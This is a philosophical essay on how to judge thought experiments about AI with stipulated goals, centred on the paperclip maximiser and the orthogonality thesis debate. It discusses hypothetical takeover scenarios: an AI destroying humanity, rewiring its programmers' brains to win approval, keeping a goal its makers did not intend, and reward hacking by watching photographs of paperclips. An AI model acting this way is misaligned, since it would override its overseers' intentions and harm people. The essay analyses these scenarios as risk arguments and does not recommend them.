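Doubling the rotor's radius quadruples the area it sweeps. If it also turns half as fast, the air moves at v/2 and the mass per second is 2m, so the lift is 2m × v/2 = mv, as before. Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that does not turn and still produces the lift L. But if we start with a small rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and keep doubling its size, we get an infinitely large rotor that does not turn and produces no lift. Norton leaves it to the reader to find the fault. A plausible diagnosis is that "an infinite rotor at rest" is not a complete description, because the lift depends on how the limit is approached.

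Arguments about superintelligence can form similar pairs. In one story the paperclip AI wipes out humanity, and in another it buys steel from us. On Norton's view, someone who accepts only the first story has to find a false premise or a bad step in the second, or show that the two describe different situations, even if the first is more gripping.

Norton's theory also explains the role of the paperclips. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift who cannot tell acceleration from gravity, and the argument is the same whatever the lift is made of. Writers who choose paperclips usually intend them to be just as irrelevant to the conclusion, but they have to show that the paperclips are irrelevant.

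Critics think Norton's theory leaves too much out. They point out that anyone can restate a laboratory experiment as an argument too, but nobody concludes that the experiment was unnecessary. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never gives a thought experiment deep justification. These objections concern what ultimately makes a thought experiment credible, so an author who is asked for a missing premise still has to supply it.

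### Thought experiments as mental models

The main rival view is that we learn from a thought experiment by building a mental model of the situation and running it, using the story as instructions. Some of what we know about the situation may not be in sentences, so we may learn something we could not easily have derived from a list of premises.

Simon Stevin's chain, from 1586, fits this view well. A chain lies over a frictionless triangular block with one side steeper than the other, and we want to know whether it will slide. Stevin imagined joining its ends with more chain that hangs below the block. If this loop began to slide, it would go on for ever, because another link would replace each one that moved away. Perpetual motion is impossible, so the loop stays still. The hanging part pulls equally on both ends, so removing it doesn't upset the balance, and the original chain must stay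 still as well. The physicist Ernst Mach thought we find this convincing because of "instinctive knowledge" picked up from a lifetime among physical objects.

The biggest difficulty for the mental-model view is explaining how running a model that isn't made of sentences can change a belief that is. Norton can also reply that people may use mental pictures to follow an argument. For stipulated goals, though, the important problem is that readers have no experience with a superintelligence to give them instinctive knowledge, as they have with chains. A reader who runs the paperclip story in their head will probably model the machine on people, films and ordinary computers, and the result may be anthropomorphic even if the author's text is not.

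Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, raise a similar problem for thought experiments about societies. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so our experience of balls and slopes carries over to new cases, but social norms vary so much that what feels like implicit knowledge of how people would behave is often just opinion or prejudice. We should be at least as cautious about a machine unlike anything we have met. So even if the mental-model view is right about how people think, an author who draws conclusions about superintelligence should write out the steps, as Norton recommends.

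### Wilkes on far-fetched cases

Even when a thought experiment spells out its steps, they take place against a background. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that far-fetched thought experiments usually fail to describe this background. She was criticizing the debate about personal identity, in which philosophers imagine people who split in two like amoebas and ask whether the original person survives. She asked how often people would split, whether they could predict or prevent it, whether pregnant women could do it, and what would happen to marriage, or to universities that doubled in size every few days.

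Wilkes treated thought experiments as a kind of experiment. An experimenter changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed, because otherwise they can't tell which change produced the result. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) describes the dilemma she drew from this. If we imagine people who split in the world as we know it, human biology rules them out. If we imagine them in some other world, it differs from ours in ways nobody has specified, and we don't know what we would want to say about anything in it. Wilkes also warned that being able to picture something does not make it possible. We can picture an iron bar floating on water, but only if we forget that iron is more than seven times as dense as water. She wanted thought experiments to be consistent with current scientific theories, not just free of contradiction.

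Her rule seems too strict. Physicists can learn from asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, although that breaks a law of nature. Beck (2016), in *Reconsidering a transplant*, replies more specifically that thought experiments about identity test our current concept of a person, so we need not predict what people would say in a world full of splitters. Beck adds that we need a full background only to support a theory. We can refute one with a single case in which we apply a concept where the theory implies that we can't, provided there is no deep impossibility hidden by the thin description.

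Beck's reply lets someone use the paperclip AI as a counterexample to the claim that any superintelligence must be benevolent, without describing the AI's power supply or the government of the day. But most arguments about stipulated goals are about what a machine would *do*, and Wilkes's complaint is much stronger against those. A second superintelligence could easily change what the first one does to us, whereas the size of the universities may be irrelevant to our concept of a person. A world that can build one superintelligence would probably also differ from ours in ways the usual story leaves out, such as having many slightly weaker AIs.

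### What a short story leaves open

Philosophers have studied the problem of unstated detail most closely in cases about knowledge. Suppose Smith has excellent evidence that a colleague owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in the office owns one. The colleague has sold the car, but someone else in the office happens to own a Ford. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers say it isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck. Edmund Gettier used examples of this kind in 1963 to argue that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

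The story does not rule out that Smith also saw the other colleague's registration papers that morning, in which case he does know that someone in the office owns a Ford. Philosophers call this a deviant realisation, a way of filling in the story that is consistent with the text but reverses the verdict.

The original verdict has at least three readings, which *Judgements about thought experiments* distinguishes as claims about what must, would or could hold in such a case. The registration papers show that the "must" claim is false. Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, prefers "would". On his view, we judge the case with the same ability we use for everyday claims such as "if you had dropped that glass, it would have broken", which can be true even though in some far-fetched case the glass would have landed on a cushion. Critics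 reply that this makes the verdict depend on how the actual world happens to be. If real people in Smith's position usually did see the papers, Williamson's claim would be false, but Gettier's point would still seem right. *Thought experiments and the problem of deviant realizations* notes that Anna-Sara Malmgren prefers "could", since one possible case of justified true belief without knowledge is enough to refute the definition.

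We can make the same three claims about "an AI that maximises paperclips", namely that it could, would or must harm humans. It could harm them if there is at least one coherent way of completing the story in which it does. The claim that it would harm them is about the circumstances in which such a machine would probably exist, so here the claim should depend on the actual world, even though that dependence troubled Williamson's critics. The claim that it must harm them allows no exceptions, even for situations in which people are useful to it.

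The phrase leaves several things open that affect what the machine does:

- **The time span.** Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips a day in its present factory, or spend 300 days building a new one that makes 100 million a day. If only the next 30 days count, the old factory yields 30 million paperclips and the new one none. Over 365 days, the old factory yields 365 million and the new one 6.5 billion. An AI with a short horizon has much less reason to make large, slow changes to the world.
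- **What counts as a paperclip.** If a loop of wire weighing a millionth of a gram qualifies, the AI can get about a million times as many from its steel as it could by making ordinary one-gram clips. If a digital picture of a paperclip qualifies, it needs computer memory and has little use for steel.
- **Attitude to risk.** Recall the AI that preferred a 1% chance of a million paperclips to a certain 5,000. If its utility were instead the square root of the number, the certain plan would score about 71 and the gamble only 10, so it would take the certain plan. It might turn down a risky attack on humans for the same reason.
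- **Rivals.** Suppose another AI wants the same resources. War would give the paperclip AI a 40% chance of getting all of them and a 60% chance of getting nothing, whereas a treaty would give it half. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips and these increase in proportion to resources, it signs the treaty. Without a rival, it has no such reason to share.

Arbital's formula fixes the time span and the attitude to risk but leaves the other two questions open. An author may answer all four however suits the argument, as long as the answers stay the same throughout. The conclusion then applies to the version with those answers, and anyone who wants to extend it to "paperclip maximisers" in general has to show that the other versions lead to the same conclusion.

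Readers also fill gaps in a thought experiment, often without noticing. The philosophers Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis propose that we complete Gettier's stories as we complete fiction, by relying on convention. This usually works for his story about Smith and the Ford, but it is riskier for stories about superintelligence, because the conventions of science fiction tend to supply one all-powerful machine, no rivals and a quick takeover.

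### Useful falsehoods

Modellers often assume things they know to be false, as well as leaving things out. Such an assumption is an idealisation if its purpose is to isolate one factor. Galileo's frictionless plane is the standard example. No laboratory can build one, but removing friction shows how gravity acts, and a physicist can add the friction back to study a real slope.

A minimal model leaves out details that the modeller doesn't plan to put back. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a checkerboard with two kinds of residents, who move if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. They are content to be in a local minority, yet after enough moves, about three-quarters of their neighbours, on average, are of their own kind. Schelling left out the landlords, laws and history of discrimination that real cities have. His model shows that mild preferences can produce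 severe segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city.

The paperclip maximiser is a minimal model. It leaves out people's mixture of motives to isolate the effect of combining great ability with a goal that does not mention humans. The objection that real AIs won't be that simple is therefore weak by itself. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman suggest that critics of a model should ask whether its false assumptions undermine its purpose, which requires saying what the purpose is.

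Norton's example of a failed idealisation is a version of Maxwell's demon that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1929. Szilard imagined a gas of one molecule in a box. Sliding a partition into the middle traps the molecule on one side, which halves the gas's volume and lowers its entropy by k log 2, or about 0.69k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The partition then acts as a piston, and the molecule's impacts on it lift a weight. Szilard argued that the second law still holds because finding out which side the molecule is on creates at least as much entropy as the engine removes.

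Norton objects that the engine runs on the random thermal motion of the molecule, while Szilard treats the partition as if it had no such motion. It must have some, with an average energy of kT/2 at temperature T. If the partition has mass m and typical speed v, then

½mv² = ½kT

so the lighter it is, the faster it moves, and the nearly massless partition of the usual story would be moving at almost infinite speed. Suppressing these fluctuations is expensive. For the odds of completing a step to be even 20 to 1, it has to create at least k log 20, or about 3k, of entropy. This is more than four times what the engine saves, and the cost recurs at many of the steps. Norton's verdict is a minority one, and most of the literature still explains the demon's failure by the cost of handling information. But the underlying rule is hard to dispute. An author may not ignore a factor in one step and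 rely on it in another.

Arguments about superintelligence can also break this rule. Suppose the AI attacks first because it can't be sure how humans will react, and then wins because it predicts every human reaction. Either assumption would be acceptable on its own, but the argument needs both, and they contradict each other.

#### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman defended a much more permissive view in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He thought we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player makes shots *as if* he knew the equations of motion and could solve them instantly. He can't, but the assumption predicts his shots well. In Friedman's view, economists may likewise assume that firms maximise their expected profits. Few managers make the calculations, but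 firms that behave very differently will tend to go out of business.

Even if an AI behaves as if it had a stored goal, we may need to know whether it really has one to predict what it will do in new conditions. This is the standard reply to anyone who defends the paperclip maximiser by saying that only the AI's behaviour matters. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the point with a used car. A test drive shows how the car runs today, but a buyer who also wants to know how it will run next winter should look under the bonnet. Similarly, a billiard player who solves equations and one who relies on years of practice might make the same shots on a level table, so we couldn't tell from those shots which kind of player we were watching. If someone tilted the table slightly, the first could adjust at once, while the second would miss.

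Friedman's defence of "as if" assumptions therefore depends on a record of successful predictions and some reason to think that new cases will resemble the old ones. We have neither for an imagined superintelligence, which also limits what Dennett's intentional stance can show about it. A thought experiment can still assume that a superintelligence acts as if it had a goal, but that assumption is not evidence about how such a system works.

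### Varying the model

If we cannot check a model's predictions, we can still check how much its result depends on its false assumptions. In robustness analysis, a modeller changes the assumptions one after another and checks whether the result still holds. If it does, it probably doesn't depend on any of the details that changed. The biologist Richard Levins summed up the idea in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

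The versions of a model must be independent, because if they all contain the same false assumption, we can't learn from their agreement what would happen without it. Replacing paperclips with staples, grains of sand or digits of pi gives three more arguments, but all four still assume an agent that maximises a single final goal. A more thorough analysis would also vary those features, the time span and the attitude to risk. Norton warns against the related mistake of treating a vivid case as typical because storytellers usually choose typical cases. Szilard's readers, for example, took one curious engine as evidence of a general link between entropy and information.

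Mayo-Wilson and Zollman list six uses of thought experiments and argue that computer simulations can be more effective for five of them, including justifying claims about what would happen and exploring how a system changes over time. The only use they concede entirely to thought experiments is drawing out our moral intuitions.

One example shows how unreliable imagination can be. Aliens and humans try to develop a shared code, but the aliens always want to mislead the humans. With two words and two things to say, no meaningful language develops, as most people would guess. The philosopher Elliott Wagner showed that, under one model of learning, adding a third word and a third thing to say produces chaos in the mathematical sense, though it seems that the addition should make no difference. The humans see through the aliens for a while, then the aliens regain the upper hand, and the slightest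 error about the present state makes it impossible to predict who will be ahead later. If two groups with three words can behave like this, we should not be very confident that we can imagine how a struggle between a superintelligence and eight billion people would go.

Programming a model also reveals hidden assumptions. Kant claimed that if everyone broke promises when convenient, nobody would believe promises. To simulate this, a programmer has to decide who hears about a broken promise, how long people remember it, and what "convenient" means. Kant didn't have to settle any of these. Someone programming a paperclip maximiser would likewise have to specify a time span, an attitude to risk and a definition of a paperclip.

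A programmer cannot put a real superintelligence into a simulation, so the program would contain a simple maximiser that chooses from a list of actions, and that list could largely determine the result. If the list omits "trade with humans", the maximiser will never trade with them. Such a simulation can test whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions and how sensitive it is to them, but not whether the assumptions are true of any future machine.

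### Four tests for a stipulated goal

These debates suggest four tests. The standard a thought experiment should meet depends on what its author wants to show. The usual standard for an argument is soundness, which requires valid steps and true premises. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) recommends soundness, along with validity and tractability, for thought experiments in the study of how people use computers. But an author who stipulates a goal does not present that premise as true, so demanding soundness in every case would be a mistake.

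The premise must be coherent, meaning that its combination of goal, ability and machinery must be possible. Wilkes's example of the iron bar shows that being able to picture something does not prove it is possible. A paperclip maximiser is also supposed to be a naturalistic goal system, so a version that had to break the laws of physics would fail, even if its description contained no contradiction.

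Norton requires that the conclusion follow from the premises the author has stated. An argument fails if it needs a detail that only the reader's imagination supplies, relies on how a person would react, or ignores a factor in one step and uses it in another.

A conclusion is robust if it survives changes to the stipulation. The changes to test should cover the object that the machine collects, the unstated details, and the features that every version of the story shares.

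*Resemblance* is the question of whether the target system, here whatever advanced AI people actually build, is like the model in the respects that matter. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman stress that reasoning alone can never establish that a system that resembles a model in some ways will also resemble it in others; establishing this takes evidence about the system.

| What the author wants to show | Coherence | Derivation | Robustness | Resemblance |
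|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: there could be such a machine | Needed | Needed only if the claim includes what the machine does | Not needed | Not needed |
| Conditional: if it wanted this, it would do that | Needed | Needed | Needed if the claim covers more than the exact case described | Not needed |
| Forecast: advanced AI will probably do that | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, together with probabilities |

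An illustration sometimes doesn't even need to claim that its scenario is possible. Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, gives the example of the sun suddenly disappearing. According to Newton's theory, the Earth would leave its orbit at once, and according to Einstein's, about eight minutes later. The example explains the difference between the theories well, whether or not the sun could really vanish. But a counterexample to the view that intelligence guarantees benevolence has to be really possible.

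A conditional needs coherence for another reason. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if the description of the machine contradicted itself, "it would destroy humanity" and "it would serve humanity" would both follow. How robust a conditional must be depends on its wording. If an author has specified the time span, the attitude to risk and everything else that matters, changing one of these produces a different conditional and does not refute the original. But a conditional about "any AI that maximises paperclips" has to hold however these details are filled in.

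Only a forecast needs to pass the resemblance test, which is usually the hardest. We can prove a conditional perfectly and still learn nothing about a machine that has no stable final goal. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely the stipulated conditions are, and none of the tests provides that estimate.

It would be unreasonable to ignore every forecast until someone has checked its predictions. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman revised their paper during the first months of COVID-19, when the early models of the disease were often wrong but governments could not wait for better ones. Modellers could still check their assumptions against what they knew, such as how fast the disease was spreading. Similarly, forecasters of superintelligence can't observe the machine they are worried about, but they can find out whether today's systems pursue goals in anything like the way they assume.

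## Can a superintelligence have such a goal, and would it keep it?

A paperclip maximiser is coherent only if a highly intelligent agent can have a goal that most people would find pointless. According to the orthogonality thesis, it can, because intelligence puts almost no limit on what an agent ultimately wants. Bostrom, who named the thesis, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point.

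He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to whatever makes the system's decisions, and making that connection may take some intelligence. And a mind that can alter itself and strongly wants to be stupid is unlikely to stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions applies to a superintelligence that wants paperclips.

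### Intelligence in the narrow sense

The thesis is easier to accept because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to ends, which he separates from being rational in a fuller sense. His example is a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his operations to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, even if every fully rational being would grasp objective moral truths and act on them, a superintelligence might not be fully rational in that sense.

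The thesis also gets some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If Hume was right, nothing that an AI discovers, about ethics or anything else, can give it a new final goal by itself. Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- An AI's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs produce. It might feel some pull from the belief that killing is wrong, and a stronger pull towards paperclips.
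- An AI might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- Engineers might build a powerful problem-solver so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and direct it at any goal they like.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states a stronger version, that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

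### Armstrong's arguments from computation

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent. An agent could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. Armstrong sets such cases aside and defends the more limited claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

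He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, and doesn't rely on moral philosophy. No computer could run AIXI, but its method is the same whether the reward comes from making paperclips or from curing patients. He then imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited computing power, trying to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

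Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. Humans would fail to build such an algorithm even if they had a million years, huge resources, and a powerful being threatening to destroy them if they failed. No form of training or evolution could produce one either. Armstrong counts a whole society as an algorithm, so even a rich society determined to achieve G would have to be incapable of it. He thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature.

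It seems clear that a determined society could make a vast number of paperclips. But people who made them for money, or to escape destruction, would stop when the payments or threats stopped. Such cases show that intelligence can serve any goal, but they don't quite show that an intelligent agent could have paperclips as its *final* goal.

AIXI leaves a similar gap. The stipulated machine's goal is paperclips, but AIXI maximises a reward signal, which can be high even when there are few paperclips. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives the example of an AI that gets its reward when a camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and learns to look at photographs of one.

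Armstrong's evidence from human beings is more direct. People have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and self-cannibals, and brilliant scientists have ranged from humanitarians to the vindictive Newton. If engineers could copy a person's brain in software, they could make an AI with any goal a human has ever had. These examples still do not show that an agent could have only one goal, but they make it hard to believe that intelligence eliminates strange goals.

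Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to AI designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes others for defending the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible and then writing as if the thesis meant we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The coherence of a stipulated goal depends only on the first claim.

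### Loosemore and the Maverick Nanny

A critic could accept all this and still say that the machines in the usual stories are impossible. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that they contradict themselves. The Nanny, from a scenario by the psychologist Gary Marcus, is an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure, which it does by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar story, a machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that we would doubt the sanity of a person who suggested such a plan to make everyone happy, yet we are supposed to call the machine superintelligent.

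Another of his targets is the Golem Genie in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. A machine with similar powers and the goal of minimising human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly. Muehlhauser and Helm use the genie to argue that no existing moral theory would be safe to enforce in this way. They give it two properties, "superpower" and "literalness", and say that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values.

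Loosemore thinks that these stories assume an AI that stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by logic and uses a utility function to rank possible states of the world. He contrasts it with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small units adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. In his view, such a system would take much more of the context into account, and one badly written goal would be less likely to lead to disaster. He adds that nobody has built a logical AI with general human-level ability, whereas people already have that ability and are, he thinks, swarm relaxation systems.

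Loosemore calls the crucial assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows this doctrine can hold uncertain beliefs, but once it has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. Yet any superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that its probabilities may be mistaken. It would also know that changes to its reasoning system can have unexpected effects, and that it has to cut every search short. A superintelligence that followed the doctrine would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as if it were infallible. Loosemore expects that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a safer, swarm-like system.

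Defenders often reply that critics like Loosemore anthropomorphise the AI by expecting it to think as we do or share our values. Loosemore answers that he holds the machine only to ordinary standards of logical consistency, which apply to any reasoner, and does not appeal to human values.

This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, but it doesn't establish the contradiction. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the Nanny that its plan conflicts with their intentions and is a perfect example of the errors it knows it can make. He says the story makes sense only if the Nanny replies, "I don't care." But that reply is contradictory only if the Nanny was trying to carry out their intentions. The Nanny should correct a false belief about what the programmers meant when they protest, but evidence about the programmers cannot show that a final goal is false, because a goal is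 not a belief. The Nanny may agree that its makers made a mistake in giving it this goal and still have no reason to change it.

A superintelligence could know what its designers intended without caring about it. The usual slogan for this is "the genie knows, but doesn't care." People are in a similar position with evolution. We know that sex evolved because it led to reproduction, but nobody thinks couples who use contraception are making a logical mistake.

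Whether Loosemore's objection succeeds therefore depends on the goal that the author has stipulated:

| Stipulated goal | What the AI does | Does it contradict itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Make people happy in the sense the programmers meant | Puts everyone on a drip despite their protests | Yes, because it ignores overwhelming evidence about what they meant |
| Never act without first asking the programmers | Rewires their brains so that they will say yes, and then asks | Yes, because the rewiring is itself an act they had not approved |
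| Get as much approval from the programmers as possible, by any means | Rewires their brains | No |
| Maximise a certain signal in human brains | Puts everyone on a drip | No |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Carries on after learning that its makers wanted something else | No |

The second and third rows concern a dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might rewire its programmers' brains to satisfy a rule about pleasing them. Loosemore asked why it would do so before checking with them, and whether greater efficiency excuses an AI from every constraint. Efficiency is no excuse if the AI must always check with them first, but if it is maximising their approval, rewiring may score higher.

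The Golem Genie's "literalness" could mean that it cannot understand what people mean, or that it understands but acts only on the exact rule it was given. On the first reading, it is hard to see how the genie could be clever enough to reshape the universe. The second reading involves no contradiction. Muehlhauser and Helm define intelligence as the power to achieve goals in many environments, which fits the second reading better, but their wording suggests the first.

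A thought experiment could instead stipulate that the AI's goal is to do what we mean. Such an AI would be much safer, and it would be clever enough to work out what we mean. But to build it, engineers would have to make it care about what we mean before it was clever enough to help them. This engineering problem does not affect whether the paperclip maximiser is possible.

### Would it see that the goal is pointless?

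In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity. Müller and Cannon argued that the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, whereas the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. In their view, a machine with greater general intelligence than ours would also be better than us at ethics and at reflecting on its goals, so it should realise that making paperclips does not justify killing people.

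Müller and Cannon illustrated this with a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose it might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they never seem to suppose it might realise that killing all humans has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon thought this limit on what it could realise was arbitrary.

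In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the AI can consider all these claims but need not accept them. He points out that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is also false, provided the number of wins stays the same. If it means causing more suffering or breaking the Ten Commandments more often, the AI can agree that killing everyone would do so and still do it, because its goal involves neither. Häggström concludes that the argument for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence in both premises.

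His reply works well against the charge of ambiguity. To escape human control, a machine needs to be good at things like planning, persuasion and engineering, and it doesn't matter whether it is also good at ethics.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see past its narrow goal and recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better one. Häggström answered that if the machine did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that". This answer defends the stipulation partly by definition, and Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what critics dispute.

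Häggström also describes what would have to be true for a superintelligence to become moral just by thinking. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and discovering them must compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but gives it some probability, which reduces the estimated risk. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10%, a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and that a moral AI would be harmless reduces it to 8%.

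A moral AI might still harm us. Suppose the objective truth is that we should create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are surely not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so the AI might replace us with something more efficient. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that almost all of the accessible universe be used for this purpose while we keep the Milky Way for ourselves.

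In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that even the Tall Order would give us less than it seems to. Its last part is close to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism, so neither is a fringe view. But Dung says internalism is about what we should *call* a moral judgement. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no motivation to follow it, but would deny that the professor sincerely makes moral judgements. Dung doesn't find this comforting, because an internalist can also accept that an AI might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and would deny only that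 the AI sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without having certain final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to this claim when he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that this would at most give an AI moral understanding, not a motive to behave morally. That reply may be inadequate if "responding" to someone's suffering includes being moved by it. But Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his view casts more doubt on forecasts about paperclip maximisers than on the coherence of the idea.

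Dung also finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward function that its trainers specify. Researchers can train systems to be very good at maximising many simple reward functions. Some video game programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether training on such rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could produce those abilities, that would indirectly limit the goals a superintelligence could have.

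### Petersen's route from learning to ethics

Petersen thinks ethics might enter while the AI is still working out what its goal is. Nobody can write out a complicated goal such as human happiness in a programming language, so an AI would have to learn it. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and if the AI has a standard for correcting its final goal, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen answers that the standard is coherence. The AI adjusts its beliefs and its half-specified goals until they fit together, much as people do when they work out what they want from life.

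Petersen argues that coherence also extends over time. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays will book a Tuesday operation without anaesthetic, then try to cancel it when the day arrives, so he has to plan ways to stop his later self. A coherent agent plans for its later self to carry on its goals. For software that can copy and redesign itself, there may be no sharp line between a later self and a descendant, or between one agent and another with connected goals. Petersen argues that the AI will also see a connection to its human designers, who aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own, and whose goals were connected with other people's. It will end up making everyone's goals cohere, and he thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

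The step from successors back to predecessors seems the weakest. The paperclip AI has an obvious reason to control its successors, because they will determine how many paperclips there are. Its predecessors' wishes can't affect that number in the same way. The AI could use those wishes as evidence about what its goal is supposed to be, but only if it already aims at what its designers had in mind. The philosopher Allan Gibbard raised a related problem for the view that coherence is enough for morality by imagining a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

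Petersen is modest about the argument. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, noting that the claims he needs are less plausible together than separately. His summary lists five that he thinks Bostrom accepts and adds the step backwards. If the six were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be

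0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30

He also makes an exception for simple goals that an AI would not have to learn. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and if the goal of making as many as possible were enough to produce a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". Most paperclip stories stipulate a goal of this kind.

### Objections from evolution

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that an AI could understand morality without adopting it. But it denies that a goal like making paperclips would survive in an AI that reflects, improves itself and competes with others. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that things agents first want as means tend to become ends under selection, and that the ultimate such end is intelligence,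 because it improves every other means. A paperclip maximiser would be at a disadvantage, it argues, because it would have to keep relating its latest physics to an everyday idea of bent wire and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable.

An older essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. It describes the disadvantage more simply, as the overhead of making useless paperclips. If one AI doubles its resources every year, and another uses enough on paperclips to grow by a factor of only 1.98, the first will be about 2.7 times as large after a century and about 23,000 times as large after a thousand years.

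A paperclip maximiser that understood this would postpone making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals, so in the meantime it could grow as fast as they did. The 2026 essay anticipates this reply, but says we must also ask whether the AI's motives would hold up under reflection and unexpected conditions. That is a fair question, but keeping the goal could put the AI at very little disadvantage, since an AI that is not yet making paperclips rarely has to think about them. Selection also needs variation, and if the AI copies its goal accurately and checks the copies, there may be few variants to select from.

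The essay calls the possibility of an AI without rivals the crux. It argues that even an AI that ruled the universe alone would need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. But the AI could want intelligence for these purposes and still have paperclips as its final goal. Even if a million years of competition would eliminate that goal, the AI might keep it long enough to destroy humanity in the first ten years. And if the essay is right, people may be no better off, since an AI devoted to its own intelligence might not care whether they survive.

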